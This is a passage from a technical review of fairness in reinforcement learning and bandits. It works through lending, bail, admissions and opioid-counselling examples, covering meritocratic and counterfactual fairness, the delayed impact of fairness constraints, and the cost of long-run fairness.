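
The size of this distortion depends on how many people the lender rejects in each group and how wrong the model is about them. Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, SELLF, tries to limit the true gap by keeping both the estimated gap and the possible distortion small. It combines PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with a model that predicts the unseen outcomes.

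SELLF can't directly measure the model's errors on rejected applicants, so it estimates them from similar people whom the lender approved at some point in training. If the lender approves one in ten applicants of a certain type, each approved applicant is weighted to represent nine rejected ones as well, compared with only one if the lender approves half. High weights make the estimate unreliable because a few unusual borrowers can change it a lot. SELLF adds a penalty based on the average squared weight, known as the Rényi divergence, which encourages the policy to approve some applicants of types it would otherwise nearly always reject. The guarantee doesn't cover types that the lender has never approved.

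In the lending test, each applicant had a credit score from 1 to 10. The score rose by one after a repayment, fell by one after a default and stayed the same after a rejection. Each lender started with funds of 1,000.

| Method | Gap in equal opportunity | Final funds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (profit only) | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| POCAR with every outcome visible | 0.05 | 1,157 |
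| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |

The paper's discussion gives SELLF's gap as 0.05. POCAR, FOCOPS and ELBERT can all limit unfairness, but here they measured it only among approved applicants. The gap they measured was zero, so they had nothing to correct and behaved much like the method that only maximised profit. SELLF was about as fair as the version of POCAR that had data on every outcome, and earned more. But SELLF's profit was about 60% lower than PPO's, which a real lender might not accept.

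The strength of the penalty also matters. In a separate test with equal accuracy as the goal, the difference between the true and estimated gaps grew during training when the penalty was weak. When the penalty was too strong, the lender approved too many people and the true gap was larger than at any other setting.

Results outside lending were mixed. In a simulation of bail decisions, SELLF reduced the accuracy gap from PPO's 0.09 to 0.05. In a simulation of school admissions, it reduced the pass-rate gap only from 0.15 to 0.12, and no method reached the target of 0.05. All three simulations started from real data but used simple, invented rules for how people change after a decision. Valdrighi and colleagues add that in high-stakes settings it may not be feasible to deploy a policy just so that it can learn.

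### Classifiers that train on their own decisions

Most of these problems can occur without a reinforcement-learning agent. Hashimoto and colleagues' autocomplete systems were ordinary supervised models, and Ensign and colleagues note that hiring and lending models have the same problem when companies retrain them on the results of past decisions. A bank that updates its classifier every year with repayment data from approved borrowers has selective labels. It may be in a worse position than an agent designed to explore, because a bank with a fixed threshold never approves applicants who score below it.

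Rejections can also change the applicants. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rejected borrower who applies to several other lenders. Each application can trigger a credit check that lowers her score, so the first bank's model will rate her as a higher risk if she applies there again. A fairness test on the original data would not detect this, and a rule that equalises approvals today can still harm a group later.

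FairSense is a tool for finding such loops before a system goes into use. A developer describes the possible designs and the ways people might respond, such as how far a rejection lowers a credit score. The tool simulates many combinations and ranks the factors by their effect on long-term fairness. She et al. argue that the description of behaviour needn't be accurate, because the aim is to learn which factors deserve attention. But the tool can rank only the factors that the developer includes, so it won't warn a bank about credit checks if the developer left them out.

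## Fairness judged at each choice

The lender in the five-loan example shut out a whole group because only two of the group's first five borrowers repaid. A fairness rule that covered every decision, including those made while the lender was still learning, could have prevented this. One such rule forbids an agent from favouring an option unless that option is better. Another forbids decisions that would change if the person's race or sex were different.

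### Never favouring a worse option

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, introduced the first rule for bandits. In each round of their model, one applicant comes from each of $k$ groups, and the lender chooses one of them. Each group $j$ has its own unknown function $f_j$, which turns an application $x_j$ into an expected reward. The functions can differ because the same test score, for example, may mean less in a wealthy group that pays for tutors. If $\pi_j$ is the probability of choosing the applicant from group $j$, the lender is fair if, with high probability, the following holds in every round and for every pair of applicants:

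$$\pi_j>\pi_{j'}\ \text{ only if }\ f_j(x_j)>f_{j'}(x_{j'}).$$

This is usually called meritocratic fairness. A lender who knew the functions could follow the rule without losing anything, by always choosing the best applicant. A lender who is still learning them does lose something, because it has to give two applicants equal chances until it is nearly certain which is better. Five loans to group B were too few to show that it was worse than group A, so a fair lender would have had to keep choosing the two groups equally often.

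The algorithm FairBandits applies the rule when each group has a fixed average reward. It keeps a confidence interval for each group and chooses at random among all the groups whose intervals connect to the highest one through a chain of overlaps. For example, if the intervals are 0.70 to 0.90 for group A, 0.55 to 0.75 for B and 0.40 to 0.60 for C, all three groups get equal chances, even though the lender can be confident that A is better than C. A and B may be equal, so they must have equal chances, and the same goes for B and C.

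These chains slow learning. An ordinary algorithm has a useful performance guarantee after roughly $k$ rounds, but FairBandits has one only after roughly $k^3$. With ten groups, that is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constants. Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can do better in general. Their proof uses groups whose neighbouring averages are either equal or about $1/(3k)$ apart. Detecting a difference that small takes about $k^2$ observations of a group, and the lender has to spread its choices over all $k$ groups until then, so the total is about $k^3$ rounds.

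When applicants also have individual features, the number of rounds needed depends on how those features relate to the reward. If the relationship is linear, the number grows only polynomially with the number of features. It can grow exponentially if people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree and no previous default. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) later improved the guarantees for the linear case, with fewer assumptions about how many applicants there are and how many the lender chooses.

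Fairness can increase regret only modestly if the options stay the same, as when a video platform keeps choosing among the same creators. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proved that, for linear rewards, the lowest achievable regret grows with $\log^2 T$ instead of $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. After a million rounds, this makes regret about 14 times as large, again ignoring constants.

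Zhang and Wang also found that slightly manipulated reward data can cause lasting unfairness without noticeably increasing regret. If two creators are about equally good, showing only one of them barely reduces the platform's reward, but the other loses all exposure. A platform that monitors only its reward would miss this unfairness.

### When rewards come later

A rule based on immediate reward would forbid some sensible decisions. It would not let a lender favour approving the first small loan in the earlier example, which loses money on average but pays off in the long run. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measured an action's quality by $Q^*(s,a)$, its long-run value if all later decisions are the best possible. Their rule for Markov decision processes is

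$$Q^*(s,a)\ge Q^*(s,a')\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(a\mid s)\ge\pi(a'\mid s).$$

The fairness condition must hold, with high probability, in every state and every round. Two actions with the same long-run value must therefore be chosen with the same probability.

At least one optimal policy always satisfies this rule, but learning one can take an extremely long time. In one example, 20 states are arranged in a row. "Right" moves the agent one state forward, or keeps it in place if it is already in the last state, and "left" sends it back to the first. The reward is 0.5 per round in every state except the last, where it may be 0.5 or 1.

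If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, left and right are equally good in every state. If it gives a reward of 1, right is better in every state. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state. Favouring right before then would be unfair if the reward is 0.5, so a fair agent must choose left and right equally often until it gets there.

It therefore reaches the end only by choosing right 19 times in a row by chance. Let $E_m$ be the average number of steps needed for $m$ rights in a row. After $m-1$ of them, the agent takes one more step and has a 50% chance of having to start again, so

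$$E_m=E_{m-1}+1+\tfrac12E_m,\quad\text{which gives}\quad E_m=2^{m+1}-2.$$

For $m=19$ this is $2^{20}-2=1{,}048{,}574$ steps. An agent without the constraint can keep going right and arrive in 19 steps. Each extra state roughly doubles the fair agent's time. With 20 states and three actions, two of which lead back to the start, the fair agent would take about 1.7 billion steps.

Jabbari and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a firm that could recruit people from unfamiliar backgrounds, which may lower its productivity at first but lead to a stronger pool of applicants later. If the benefit came only after many consecutive rounds of such recruitment, the firm would be in a similar position to the agent. The rule stops the firm from neglecting the unfamiliar group, but also from favouring that group for long enough to discover the benefit. Many standard algorithms explore by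 favouring the options whose value is most uncertain, which the rule generally forbids.

### Two ways to relax the rule

Jabbari and colleagues considered two weaker rules. Approximate-choice fairness lets the agent choose a worse action more often than a better one, provided their probabilities differ by no more than $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the agent in the chain can go right 55% of the time and then needs about 190,000 steps on average to reach the end. That is less than a fifth of the original number, but the time still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 for each extra state.

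Approximate-action fairness relaxes the comparison of values instead. It protects an action only if its long-run value is more than $\alpha$ higher than the other's:

$$Q^*(s,a)>Q^*(s,a')+\alpha\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(a\mid s)\ge\pi(a'\mid s).$$

This helps because discounting makes distant rewards nearly irrelevant. Suppose the last state in a chain of 100 gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Going right from the first state is then worth only about 0.000015 more than going left, out of a total value of about 5. The exact rule requires the agent to detect this difference before it favours either action. With $\alpha=0.01$, the relaxed rule lets the agent ignore it. The agent needs to look only as far ahead as rewards still matter, regardless of the number of states.

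The algorithm Fair-E³ uses this fact. In a state it has too little data on, it takes random actions for a fixed number of steps and records what happens. After enough of these random walks, it can estimate the value of every action in that state. From then on, it chooses there only among actions whose estimated values are close to the best, so it never favours one that is much worse. If it is likely enough to soon reach another state with too little data, it heads for one. Otherwise, it collects reward where it is.

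The time Fair-E³ needs grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, because its random walks have to be long enough to cover all the rewards that matter. It therefore needs the most time when the designer cares about effects far in the future and sets the discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1. With two actions, the exponential factor is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, for $\gamma=0.9$, and $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for $\gamma=0.99$. Jabbari and colleagues proved that every approximate-action fair algorithm has this kind of exponential dependence. Reuel and Ma's description of the relaxed rule as allowing learning in polynomial time is therefore true only if the discount factor is fixed.

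Fair-E³'s guarantee is also too weak to be useful in practice. For 20 states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and tolerances of 0.1, the formula gives more than $10^{29}$ steps even without its constants, far more than the exact rule's million steps on the 20-state chain. Jabbari and colleagues didn't try to optimise the formula, and the algorithm may well be faster than its guarantee.

### What the rule permits

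Meritocratic fairness in a Markov decision process protects actions, which may not correspond to people. Suppose each state describes one applicant and the actions are to approve or reject. The rule compares approving a woman with rejecting her, but doesn't compare her treatment with that of a man with the same record, because he is in a different state. If approval is the better action for both, the lender can approve him every time and her half the time without breaking the rule. Jabbari and colleagues left open whether a stronger rule could cover decisions made at different times without a large loss of performance.

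Even when the actions correspond to groups, the rule allows what they call "conditional discrimination". Suppose a firm chooses between an applicant from group A and one from group B 100 times, and each group has the better applicant in 50 of them. The firm can choose A whenever A is better and toss a coin whenever B is better. Group A then gets about 75 of the jobs and group B about 25, although the firm never gives a worse applicant a higher chance than a better one.

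Jabbari and colleagues reply that their rule is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. This supports their negative result, since learning under any stricter rule that includes theirs must be at least as slow, but it's a poor defence of Fair-E³, because an algorithm that follows the rule may still discriminate. Calibrated fairness, which Reuel and Ma also describe, is one stricter alternative for bandits. It requires a group's chance of selection to match the chance that it has the best candidate, so the firm couldn't decide by coin toss when B has an advantage.

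A more serious problem is that the rule measures merit by reward. Joseph and colleagues use expected reward instead of the separate measure of similarity that Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness requires, so their rule is consistent with the designer's goal. But if customers buy less from salespeople of one race because of prejudice, hiring those salespeople brings in less reward, and the rule lets the firm favour everyone else. An optimal policy can always satisfy the rule, so the rule does not correct a biased reward.

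Zhang and Wang mention work by Grazzi and colleagues (2022) that compares candidates by their rank within their own group. A salesperson in the top tenth of one group would count as equal to one in the top tenth of the other, even if their sales differ. This removes the effect of the prejudice if the groups are equally able, but it would also remove any real difference in ability from the comparison.

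### Whether the decision would have been different

Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different. Kusner and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for single predictions, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extended it to sequences of decisions. Let $Z$ be the attribute and $A_t$ the action at time $t$. For a person with a given history and actual attribute $z$, a policy is fair if

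$$P\big(A_t^{Z\leftarrow z'}=a\big)=P\big(A_t^{Z\leftarrow z}=a\big)$$

for every action $a$ and every other possible value $z'$. The notation $Z\leftarrow z'$ means that we set the attribute to $z'$ and work out how the person's state would have developed, while keeping past actions and all the unexplained influences on that person the same.

As with classifiers and clustering, withholding the sensitive attribute from an agent isn't enough to make its decisions fair. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. An agent that allocates care by reported pain would give Hispanic patients too little, even if it had no data on ethnicity.

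Their solution is to estimate what each person's state would have been under every value of the attribute, and give the agent the full list. The list is the same whichever group the person belongs to, so any policy based only on the list is counterfactually fair. If the estimates are wrong, the policy may still be unfair.

Wang and colleagues estimate the missing states by assuming that unexplained influences add to the state. Suppose Hispanic patients' pain reports average 4 and other patients' average 6. A Hispanic patient who reports 5 is 1 above her group's average, so the method estimates that she would have reported 7 if she weren't Hispanic. *PyCFRL* (2025), a Python library, implements the method.

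The additive assumption is doubtful here because the second group's reports vary twice as much as the first's. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) matches people by rank instead. If both groups' reports follow bell curves, a report of 5 puts the patient at about the 84th percentile of her group. The same percentile in the other group is 8, so the agent gets the pair (5, 8). It would get the same pair for a non-Hispanic patient who reported 8, so it must treat the two patients alike.

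In later weeks, a patient's pain also depends on her earlier pain and the care she received. The method therefore ranks her among people in her group with the same previous state and action. It then finds the person at the same rank among people in the other group whose previous state matches her estimated counterfactual state. Each week's estimate depends on the week before, so the method has to work forwards from the first week.

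### The causal assumptions

The distribution-mapping method needs weaker assumptions than the additive one, but they are still demanding. No unrecorded factor can affect both the agent's actions and what happens next. The present state, action and attribute must contain everything from the past that matters for the next state. The unexplained influences on each part of the state must be expressible as a single number, and raising that number must always raise that part of the state, in every group.

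Zhang and colleagues consider the last condition plausible if the hidden number is a patient's actual pain and the state is the pain she reports. The condition fails if some influence raises reported pain in one group and lowers it in another, because people at the same rank in the two groups would then no longer correspond. Researchers can't check this directly because they never see the same patient with a different ethnicity.

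The method also requires the patient's attribute to find her rank. A hospital would therefore have to use ethnicity to make decisions that don't depend on it, much as balanced clustering needs the protected attribute to keep groups mixed. The definition keeps past actions fixed, so it doesn't compensate a patient who received less care earlier because of her ethnicity.

Zhang and colleagues simulated populations in which the true counterfactuals were known, and measured how often a policy's decision changed when the attribute did. When the additive assumption was false, their method was fairer than every alternative except choosing at random. With 1,000 people in the training data, about 4% of its decisions changed. The fairer policy received less reward than one that used all the data. When the additive assumption was true, the two methods were about equally fair.

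The researchers also ran tests that violated their own assumptions. In two of the four simulations, the share of decisions that changed stayed at around 10% or less. In the other two it rose gradually, though the method remained among the fairest. In a simulation with 20 state variables instead of one or two, the method needed more data to reach a similar result.

### Opioid counselling in the PowerED study

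PowerED, a trial of follow-up care for emergency patients in Michigan who had misused opioid painkillers, motivated both counterfactual methods. In *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023) report on the 228 patients whose care a contextual bandit algorithm chose. Each week for 12 weeks, the algorithm assigned each patient a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. It used data on pain, substance use and earlier opioid misuse, but not race or sex.

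The algorithm was designed to lower patients' self-reported risk while saving counsellors' time. Live calls fell from 33.5% of its choices in the first five weeks to 16.4% after 125 weeks, so it mattered more who received them.

Zhang and colleagues used the records of 207 patients to train new policies and compare their fairness. The table shows the estimated share of decisions that would change if the patient's attribute were different.

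| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves the attribute out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Additive method | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| Distribution mapping | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out the attribute removed most of the unfairness. Distribution mapping removed somewhat more for education, ethnicity and age, but did slightly worse for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little effect on the pain scores, in which case the method's estimation errors would outweigh its benefit.

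The percentages are weaker evidence than those from the simulations, because nobody knows the patients' true counterfactual states. Zhang and colleagues had to calculate the percentages using their own method's estimates of those states, which may favour that method. The trial also included only ten Hispanic patients, too few to test for the under-reporting of pain that motivated the work.

All the policies had nearly the same estimated return, and even random choice was within 1% of the best, so the results also don't show that fairness can be achieved with little loss of return. One likely reason for the similar returns is that patients reported the lowest possible risk in 81% of the weeks with data, which left little room for any policy to improve the score. Piette and colleagues think some patients under-reported their risk, so the reward may not have reflected real differences in who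 needed help.

No patient received care chosen by the new policies, and counterfactual fairness wouldn't measure whether that care met patients' needs. Random choice scores a perfect 0% in the table, and a policy that never gave anyone a live call would too.

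## Fairness judged by long-run outcomes

A lender can follow a fairness rule in every decision and still leave a group worse off a few years later, because repayments and defaults change people's credit scores. Research on long-term fairness judges a policy by these later effects. According to *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers also call this temporal, sequential or dynamic fairness, and often use the terms interchangeably even though they cover different problems.

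### When equal lending lowers credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, introduced the standard model. A person with credit score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. The lender's expected profit $u$ and the expected change $\Delta$ in the borrower's score are

$$u(x)=u_+\rho(x)+u_-(1-\rho(x)),\qquad \Delta(x)=c_+\rho(x)+c_-(1-\rho(x)).$$

Here $u_+$ and $c_+$ are the gains from a repayment, and $u_-$ and $c_-$ are the (negative) effects of a default. A rejection changes nothing. In one of the paper's tests, a repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and the lender loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repayment. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average if her chance of repaying is above 150/225, or 67%, but the lender profits on average only if her chance is above 80%.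 Between 67% and 80%, the average loan helps the borrower but loses the lender money, and below 67% it hurts both.

Liu and colleagues proved that a lender interested only in profit never lowers a group's average score if, as here, the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score. A fairness constraint can lower the average by leading the lender to approve people whose chance of repayment is below 67%.

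Suppose group A has 100 applicants: 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 70% chance and 60 with a 50% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points respectively. The lender approves the most creditworthy people first.

| Share of group A approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −3.0 |
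| 100% | −10.5 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves 20% of group A. In group B, it approves the 80% of applicants who have a 90% chance of repaying and rejects the rest, who have a 50% chance. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups, and the most profitable rate depends on the groups' sizes. If group A makes up 40% of all applicants, the lender chooses a rate of 40%, and group A gains more than it would without the constraint. If group A makes up only 10%, the lender chooses 80%, because it would lose more by turning away good customers in group B than by making bad loans in group A. Group A's average score then falls.

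Equal opportunity can cause the same harm, although Liu and colleagues found conditions under which it avoids harm that demographic parity causes. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if the lender would otherwise approve a smaller share of that group than of the other group but a larger share of its would-be repayers, because equalizing the true positive rates then means rejecting some of those repayers.

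Liu and colleagues tested the constraints on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it, because a more cautious lender can expand its lending further before its loans reduce the average score.

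They also proposed choosing the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example above, the lender would approve 40% of group A if it could afford to. The drawback is that the lender has to predict how loans affect people. A constraint on approval rates doesn't require that prediction, but without it nobody can tell whether the constraint helps.

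### Lending over many rounds

Liu and colleagues modeled one round of lending. D'Amour and colleagues simulated many rounds in 2020, and *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the results. A lender that equalized true positive rates in each round lent too much to the group with lower scores, and the gap in credit scores became wider than under a lender that maximized profit. But the group also received significantly more loans, so whether it was worse off depends on how much access to credit matters compared with a good credit score.

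Equal true positive rates in each round also did not produce equal rates overall. The reason is easiest to see with invented numbers for two years:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: approved / would repay | 40 / 80 | 10 / 20 |
| Year 2: approved / would repay | 18 / 20 | 72 / 80 |
| Both years | 58 / 100 | 82 / 100 |

In the first year, the lender approves 50% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second year it approves 90%. Over both years, it approves 58% of these applicants in group A and 82% in group B, because most of those in group A applied in the first year, when the lender was stricter.

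*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) used nearly the same credit data but different assumptions about how people respond, and reached a more favourable conclusion. Equal opportunity improved outcomes for both groups, while demographic parity harmed the advantaged group temporarily but eventually left everyone better off. The credit data alone therefore can't show which constraint helps.

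### What should be equal over time

One option is to require equal average returns. In 2021 Wen and colleagues extended demographic parity to Markov decision processes in this way, and Satija and colleagues later set a limit on the gap between groups. If $J_g$ is the average return to a member of group $g$, the requirement is

$$|J_A-J_B|\le\varepsilon.$$

The return here is the benefit to the people affected, which may differ from the lender's profit. Two groups can have equal returns and still be treated unequally over time. If group A gets a benefit of 1 every year for ten years, and group B gets nothing for five years and then 2 a year for the next five, both receive 10 in total before discounting. People in group B who needed a loan in the first five years may find this unfair.

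Deng and colleagues (2022) avoid this by applying a fairness constraint at every step. But a stepwise constraint can forbid a temporary programme that lends more to a group until its credit scores catch up. A stepwise constraint on a rate, such as the true positive rate, also permits the unequal totals in the two-year example.

ELBERT, a 2024 method that also appeared in the SELLF tests, compares total benefit with total need. For each group it calculates

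$$\frac{\sum_t\gamma^t\,\text{benefit}_t}{\sum_t\gamma^t\,\text{need}_t}.$$

If benefit means the number of creditworthy people approved and need means the number who applied, the ratios in the two-year example are 58% and 82% without discounting. This measure detects the gap that the stepwise constraint misses, but its accuracy depends on how need is measured. If creditworthy women stop applying after repeated rejections, counting applications will treat their need as zero, and the lender's ratio may look better.

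An agent that has to equalize totals also needs a record of past decisions. To reach a 60% rate for both groups in the example, the lender would have to approve all 20 creditworthy applicants from group A in the second year, but only 50 of the 80 from group B. It can't calculate these numbers from the second year's applicants alone, so the state has to include running totals from the first year. The correction is also hard to justify to the 30 creditworthy applicants the lender rejects, who gained nothing from the earlier imbalance.

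A similar problem arises when one agent has several tasks. If a bank's agent gives group A more credit cards and group B more mortgages, the groups may have equal total returns but unequal chances of owning a home. A separate constraint for each task would prevent this but leave the agent fewer policies to choose from.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function scores all the groups' returns together, with no strict requirement of equality. The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}\le v_{(2)}\le\dots\le v_{(n)}$, and gives the lower ones at least as much weight:

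$$W(v)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,v_{(i)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge0.$$

For two groups, let the worse-off group have a weight of 1 and the better-off group a weight of 0.5.

| Returns | Sum | Gap | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 11 | 1 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| (2, 10) | 12 | 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 |

The function ranks (5, 6) above (2, 10), even though its sum is smaller. It also ranks (5, 6) above (5, 5), whereas a rule that only minimised the gap would choose (5, 5), taking a unit from one group without helping the other. With equal weights, the function would be the ordinary sum, and with weights of 1 and 0 it would depend only on the worse-off group's outcome.

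Someone still has to choose the weights, and the ranking can depend on them. For example, (2, 10) beats (5, 6) if the better-off group's weight is above 0.75. A welfare function makes this value judgement explicit, but it can't determine which weights are right. It also doesn't set a minimum for any group, because a large enough gain for the better-off group can outweigh a loss for the other whenever both weights are positive.

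### How a constraint enters training

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to raise its average return $J$. The agent tries out the policy, then makes actions more likely if the return that followed them was higher than a baseline $b$, such as the average return. In a simple version, the direction of the change is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,(G_t-b)\Big].$$

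To limit the gap in returns between groups, a designer can subtract a penalty and have the agent maximise

$$J(\theta)-\lambda\big(|J_A(\theta)-J_B(\theta)|-\varepsilon\big).$$

This resembles the penalty for classifiers, except that the algorithm learns $\lambda$, called the multiplier, during training. After each batch of decisions, with step size $\eta$, it sets

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(|J_A-J_B|-\varepsilon)\big).$$

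Suppose the multiplier starts at $\lambda=0.5$, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. If the gap is 3, the multiplier rises to 0.7, so unfairness counts for more in the next update. If the gap then falls to 0.5, the multiplier drops to 0.65. The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, but the policy can violate the constraint while the multiplier adjusts.

When group A is behind, the penalty in effect adds $\lambda$ times group A's benefit to the agent's reward and subtracts $\lambda$ times group B's. The agent can therefore earn reward by making group B worse off. The generalised Gini function doesn't create this incentive because none of its weights are negative.

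ELBERT's ratio is not a sum of rewards, but the quotient rule makes it usable. If a group's total benefit is $S$ and its total need is $D$, then

$$\nabla\frac{S}{D}=\frac{\nabla S}{D}-\frac{S\,\nabla D}{D^2}.$$

Both $\nabla S$ and $\nabla D$ are ordinary policy gradients, so the agent can estimate them from the decisions it has already made.

### A lender whose applicants respond

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, July 2026) presents a lending simulator in which people apply less often if their group gets few loans. Its population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women comes from the Adult census data. Men start with more wealth on average, but both groups have the same range of default risks, from 5% to 25%. A repaid loan earns the lender 18% interest and raises the borrower's wealth by 17% of the loan. A default costs the lender the whole loan but leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged.

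A group applies more often when it is wealthier than average, and each approval briefly encourages more applications from the same group. This creates a feedback loop in which men, who start richer, apply more, receive more loans, and become richer still. If a lender approved everyone, men's wealth would grow about ten times as fast as women's.

Palit and colleagues compared two main learners. One used an ordinary policy gradient and treated the population as fixed. The other used a "performative" policy gradient, which also calculates how a change in policy would affect future wealth and applications. Each learner trained for 1,000 episodes, then made decisions for another 3,000 while continuing to learn. They repeated every experiment ten times.

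The learners had six fairness goals, three for equal opportunity, measured by true positive rates, and three for equality of outcome, measured by average wealth. For each measure, one goal was to raise the sum across the groups, another was to raise the level of the worse-off group, and the third was to reduce the gap between groups.

The performative learner earned more and left a smaller wealth gap under all six goals. The ordinary learner ended up approving nearly everyone under five of them. Under the sixth, reducing the wealth gap, it overshot, and women's wealth grew five times as fast as men's. A third learner, Soft Actor-Critic, settled on a fixed score cutoff whatever its goal.

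This comparison shows the value of knowing how people will respond, but it doesn't show that an agent can learn this. The performative learner plans with a built-in model of how loans change wealth and applications in the simulator. A real lender would have to estimate those responses and might get them wrong.

The table shows results for the performative learner when its fairness goal was to reduce a gap, alongside two reference policies. Wealth is in thousands of dollars. The growth figures follow from the wealth gaps and growth ratios that Palit and colleagues report.

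| Policy | Share of the profit-only agent's profit | Final wealth gap | Men's average growth | Women's average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | 1,181 | 1,490 | 320 |
| Equal opportunity | 99% | 1,087 | 1,430 | 360 |
| Equal outcome, fixed penalty | 65% | 47 | 770 | 740 |
| Equal outcome, learned penalty | 17% | 72 | 1,050 | 1,000 |
| Approve everyone | 15% | 3,263 | 3,600 | 350 |

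Equal opportunity had little effect because the agent soon equalized the true positive rates, so the multiplier fell to its minimum and the agent went back to maximizing profit. Men still applied about four times as often as women and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. Across the three equal-opportunity goals, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan.

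When the agent tried to reduce the wealth gap, nearly everyone received a loan at some point. The gap still grew from 13 to 47, but it was small compared with the growth in wealth. Compared with the results under the profit-only agent, women gained more than twice as much and men gained about half as much.

*Simulating Eutopia* reports as its main finding that an agent with this goal keeps two thirds of the maximum profit, but according to an appendix, this result used a fixed penalty. With the learned multiplier that the main text describes, the agent kept only 17%. The wealth gap also varied widely across the ten runs, with an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 298. Men must therefore have been ahead in some runs and women in others, so some individual runs had larger gaps than the average.

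The other two goals also measured outcomes but failed to equalize wealth. When the agent was trained to raise the groups' total wealth or the wealth of the poorer group, women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's. With the second goal, the agent ended up approving everyone, presumably after women had pulled ahead, and the feedback loop then kept increasing their lead.

The simulator also favours generous lending because a default never makes a borrower poorer. It therefore can't reproduce the harm that Liu and colleagues found, where too many loans lower a group's scores. Palit and colleagues describe their equal-opportunity result as the same delayed impact, but it occurs because men apply more often. If defaults reduced wealth, lending to nearly everyone might look much worse.

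### The price of long-term fairness

Fairness can reduce a decision-maker's utility by a smaller share over a long period than in a single round. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) call this share the price of fairness, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a total loss. (For clustering, the price of fairness is a ratio of costs instead.) Their fairness requirement limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the decisions.

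In a single round, a rule against widening the gap between two groups' average scores can eliminate nearly all of a lender's profit, even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 99 in each are poor candidates for a loan. The last person in group A is a profitable customer, but the last person in group B isn't. Lending to the profitable customer would probably raise her score and therefore group A's average. To follow the rule, the lender has to either turn her away and lose its entire profit, or offset the expected rise by making harmful loans to other people in group A.

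Jabbari and Wang proved that simple investment policies can eliminate the gap over many rounds at a low cost. These policies lend to people whose scores will probably improve, even if the first loans lose money. In the model of Liu and colleagues, these are the people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying. If a lender normally earns 1 unit of profit a year and has to invest a total of 3 units to raise a group's scores, the investment takes 30% of its profit over ten years but only 3% over a hundred.

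This result seems to conflict with the large losses of profit in Eutopia, probably because scores in Jabbari and Wang's model have a maximum, so a group that is behind can catch up permanently. Wealth in Eutopia has no maximum and the richer group keeps applying more often, so the lender must keep spending to stop the gap from reopening. The loss from long-term fairness therefore depends on whether the cause of the gap goes away.

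A fairer policy can also be better for the lender in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers lenders that choose a weight for fairness using today's data and then face a population changed by their decisions. Suppose a lender earns 1 from a repayment and loses 4 from a default, and an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying. The lender breaks even on her first loan, on average. If she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 85%, and the expected profit on that loan is 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. If she defaults, the lender can reject her next time. Approving her first loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in the next round, compared with nothing if the lender rejects her.

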